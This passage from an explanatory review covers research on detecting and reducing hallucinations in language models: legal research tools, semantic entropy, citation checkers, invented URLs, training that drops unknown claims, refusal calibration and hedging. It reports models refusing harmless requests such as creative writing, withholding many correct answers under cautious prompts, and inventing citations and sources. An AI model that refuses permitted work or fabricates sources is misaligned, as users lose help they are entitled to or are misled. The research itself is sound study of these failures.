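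Legal research companies advertised RAG as a near-complete cure for hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, the source of the 17 to 33 percent rate mentioned earlier. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and checked the answers from GPT-4 and three commercial tools by hand. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, answered 65 percent of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two commercial tools. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent. The commercial tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped, but the companies' claims were far too strong.

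A database of real cases isn't enough to prevent legal errors. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from the abortion case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* does set out that standard, so comparing the answer with the opinion would not reveal the mistake. Most retrieval systems choose passages whose wording resembles the question, and similar wording is weak evidence that a ruling still applies or binds the relevant court.

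### Finding fabrications by asking again

A fabricated claim needs no replacement, so an editor only has to find it. One method is to ask the model the same question several times, because a model without information about a subject often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

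$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday ten times and gives five different dates twice each. Every $p_k$ is 0.2, so the entropy is $\ln 5\approx1.61$. If nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.33, and if all ten agree, it is 0. A system could withhold or check an answer whenever the entropy exceeds a chosen limit.

A mistake that the model repeats ten times also has an entropy of 0. The method therefore catches arbitrary inventions but misses errors that the model learned from its training text, a limit that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. It also misses inventions that the model repeats, such as the nonexistent software packages that models recommended in all of Spracklen and colleagues' reruns. It can also raise false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave 1 October 1998 in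 some answers and only the year in others. The program put these answers in separate groups, although all were right.

Farquhar and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. The models were from 2023 and were small or medium-sized.

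Later work found that the result depends heavily on the task. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested six open models and found that semantic entropy did best on questions where the model lacked the facts, including questions about things that don't exist. It did badly when the prompt contained passages that contradicted each other, because the models tended to give the same unsupported answer every time. With such passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 for one Qwen model, slightly worse than guessing. A method based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, reached 0.72.

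Agnimo, Korba and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (May 2026). They applied 46 uncertainty measures to three models on four tasks: short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about invented things, and answers based on a supplied document. Most measures worked at least moderately well on the short questions but were close to guessing on the supplied documents. Their ranking also changed with the task. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task.

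On the supplied documents, answer length was the best predictor of hallucination for Llama 2 13B, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty measure. The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth to 85 percent in the longest, presumably because a longer answer has more chances for error. Token count was also among the seven best predictors on average, unlike semantic entropy.

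Hajji and colleagues compared far fewer measures, which may explain why semantic entropy performed best in their study. Agnimo and colleagues used only small models from 2023, because they needed answers that people had already labelled, so their rankings may not carry over to current chatbots. The instability across tasks is still a good reason to test a measure on the intended task before relying on it. Agnimo and colleagues also compared claims that conflicted with the supplied document with claims that had no basis in it. The measures ranked similarly for both, so an editor probably can't use uncertainty alone to decide whether to correct a claim or delete it.

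### Looking up sources

Citations can be tested more directly, by looking up whether the source exists. In *CheckIfExist*, Abbonato (2026) describes a tool that compares each reference with three databases of scholarly publications and scores how closely the details match. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested this tool and four similar ones on documents with hallucinated references. The tools often gave useful warnings, but they sometimes misread references or returned inconsistent results, and their databases had gaps.

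These weaknesses matter when a flag leads to a penalty. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, used an automatic checker in 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references before review. The organisers acknowledged a significant rate of false alarms. Fabricated references are also rare in accepted papers. An audit of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another conference, found them in 53 (about 1 percent). A checker with a false alarm rate of only 2 percent would wrongly flag about 96 of the other papers, so a person has to confirm each flag.

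Web addresses are easy to test, but a dead link may have worked once. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates links that went stale from addresses that models invented. Eight models with web search invented 4.8 percent of the addresses they gave. Two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7 percent. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3 percent of them, or about 15 per question. OpenAI's agent gave 41 and invented 3.5 percent, which is one or two per question and a lower rate than the average for the eight search models.

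Looking up sources removes invented ones, but not real ones that don't support the claim. In Magesh and colleagues' study, Westlaw's tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a paragraph that doesn't exist in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, though the Rules themselves are real. LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A company could keep that promise in a narrow sense if every link led to a real case, even if the answer misdescribed the case. Magesh and colleagues count a false claim of support as a hallucination, which is a more useful definition for a lawyer who has to rely on the answer.

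The newer HalluHard results show the same gap, since most of the unsupported claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made with web search cited real sources. To catch these claims, a checker must open the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. This takes much longer than looking up whether the source exists, and an automatic judge can get it wrong.

### Training a model to leave claims out

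Developers can also try to prevent a model from fabricating. After pretraining, they usually train it on example answers. If those answers contain facts the model never learned, they can teach it to make confident statements without any basis. Becker and colleagues, whose August 2026 study was the source of the earlier refusal rates for invented concepts, tried removing such facts from the examples.

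Recall Rewrite uses GPT-5-mini to split each example answer into claims and write five questions about each claim. The untrained model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. This process kept about 79 percent of the factual claims.

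The trained models were then asked about 500 varied subjects, such as places and computing topics, and asked for biographies of 500 people. The table also includes an earlier method, UNIT-cut, which removes from the examples any claims that the untrained model gives a low probability. The counts of unsupported claims are estimates from the published percentages.

| Training | Varied subjects, supported claims | Varied subjects, unsupported | Biographies, supported claims | Biographies, unsupported |
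|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 | about 1,900 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

In the biographies, Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 unsupported claims but also 2,500 supported ones. On the varied subjects, it removed more supported claims (1,900) than unsupported ones (1,300). UNIT-cut removed a quarter to a third of the unsupported claims and almost no supported ones, so it looks better for ordinary use. But it lowered the model's refusal rate on questions about invented concepts by about 6 points compared with ordinary training. It seems to remove doubtful details without teaching the model to recognise when a subject doesn't exist.

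The study's headline score exaggerates the improvement. On biographies, the average share of supported claims per answer rose from 34.1 to 76.4 percent, but this average counts a refusal as fully supported. Recall Rewrite refused 252 of the 500 requests, and those refusals account for 50.4 of the 76.4 points. For the biographies it did write, the average was about 52 percent. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects a more cautious model. They also excluded claims that their checker marked as unknown, some of which may be fabrications.

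A separate experiment supports their explanation of why the method works. They trained three versions on the same questions with the same number of refusals, and varied only the share of factual claims in the examples that were known. When all the claims were known, 51.8 percent of the claims in the biographies were supported. This fell to 39.5 percent when half were known and 39.1 percent when none were. Removing only some of the unknown claims from the training examples may therefore achieve very little.

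Recall Rewrite doesn't address opinions stated as fact, because it treats subjective statements as needing no knowledge and leaves them unchanged in the examples. The trained model also refused 30 of 541 requests in an instruction-following test. Most of the refused requests were for creative writing, where an invented person or place would have been harmless.

### Telling a model to be careful

A simpler approach is to tell the model in the prompt to answer only when it is sure. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models then refuse the right questions. They ran 16 models on SimpleQA's short factual questions, let them refuse, and then made them answer the questions they had refused. From the two runs they estimated a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it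 wrong. An index of 1 means that, of any two questions, the model is more likely to refuse the one it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.52, GPT-4.1 0.28 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.12.

They also gave five models four prompts that urged different degrees of caution. The number of correct answers fell on average by 80 percent of its mean between the prompts that produced the fewest and the most refusals, so a model that averaged 10 correct answers per 100 questions would have lost 8. Accuracy on the questions the models did answer rose by 49 percent of its mean. The Refusal Index barely changed on average, though it fell for two models and rose for three. Cautious prompts therefore made the models refuse more often without making them much better at choosing what to refuse. A scoring rule that penalises mistakes, like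 the one Kalai and colleagues propose, could have the same problem if developers respond only by making their models more reluctant to answer.

Even a model with a good index can withhold many right answers. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions, answered 9 percent correctly and answered about 6 percent incorrectly. By Pan and colleagues' formula, it would have got roughly a quarter right if it had answered everything, so it withheld about twice as many correct answers as it gave. It also avoided giving wrong answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. That trade might suit a hospital but probably not somebody solving a crossword.

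Models that use retrieval still need to refuse well. Across five open models, the index averaged 0.48 on questions the models answered from memory, 0.32 when the supplied text lacked the answer, and 0.24 when it contained conflicting answers. So a search that returns the wrong pages may make a model worse at recognising when it should decline.

### Marking what nobody has confirmed

Some unverifiable claims are worth keeping with a label, but an invented book still has to be deleted. For example, "A neighbour says that Messi sings to his family" is useful to a biographer if the neighbour exists and the text makes clear that nobody else has confirmed the claim.

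Hedges help only if they appear more often on false claims than on true ones. Suppose a text contains 80 true and 20 false claims, and the reader ignores everything marked "may". If the model marks 15 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones, the reader is left with 70 true claims and 5 false ones. Placing the same 25 hedges at random would leave about 60 true claims and 15 false ones, and hedging every claim would leave none.

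Ordinary chatbots place hedges poorly. In "Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?" (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva found that how decisively models worded their answers poorly matched how consistently they repeated them. Training can improve this. In "Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" (2024), Band and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to state its confidence in long answers. Its answers were about as accurate as those of models trained only for factual accuracy, and readers who relied on its answers made better-calibrated predictions.

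Hedges also affect how people use a model's answers. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so the wording of a hedge may matter.

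When a model states an opinion as fact, the remedy is to attribute the opinion to someone who holds it, not to hedge it. A hedge such as "Messi may be the best player in the world" still treats the question as one that more evidence could settle. Perplexity called Chadwick Boseman's achievements heroic, an opinion it had copied from a *Guardian* writer, and could have fixed the sentence by naming that writer. But a model without a source can invent a critic or claim that "many experts" agree, which is worse than leaving the opinion unattributed.

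There seems to be no good published measurement of how reliably chatbots attribute contested opinions when told to. The nearest evidence is the study of Wikipedia neutrality edits by Ashkinaze and colleagues, described earlier, in which crowdworkers judged the models' rewrites more neutral than the editors' versions 70 percent of the time. But those models mostly removed or softened loaded words, which can hide an opinion without saying who holds it.

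### Narrowing an overclaim

A claim that is too broad needs the missing details, an overstated cause needs a weaker verb such as "was associated with", and only excess certainty needs a hedge such as "may". For example, if a trial enrolled only people aged 50 to 70 with knee arthritis, "The drug may reduce arthritis pain in adults" is still too broad, because it covers younger adults and other joints.

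The methods for catching fabrications help little here. A lookup will confirm that the trial exists. If the model writes the broad sentence ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is 0. If it writes the broad version five times and the narrow version five times, the entropy rises to 0.69, because the narrow claim doesn't imply the broad one and the program puts them in separate groups. The score shows that the answers differ but not which version the evidence supports.

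General instructions to be accurate can make overgeneralisation worse. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary. They recommend lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in choosing tokens, and testing models for overgeneralisation before use. A more specific instruction might work better, such as one to keep the past tense, the patient group, the comparison and the length of the trial, but this is a guess that needs the same kind of test.

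A separate checking step is more promising. It tests whether the source implies each sentence of a summary. The dulaglutide summary described earlier would fail this test. *Verifiable by Construction* already has rules for naming the fault that such a comparison finds. The models in Zyskind's study rejected most of their false claims when they checked the cited papers separately, but he didn't test whether they could then rewrite their answers correctly. There is therefore much less evidence for repairing overclaims than for detecting fabrications, and it mostly measures the overclaiming itself.

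Narrowing can also make a summary worse. A summary that keeps every dose, age limit and confidence interval is nearly as long as the abstract, and a reader may miss the detail that matters. Narrowing can also understate the evidence. If a dozen large trials had found that the drug relieves arthritis pain in adults of all ages, "in one trial of 120 people, the drug slightly reduced knee pain" would be true, but it would leave a patient with far too little confidence in the treatment.
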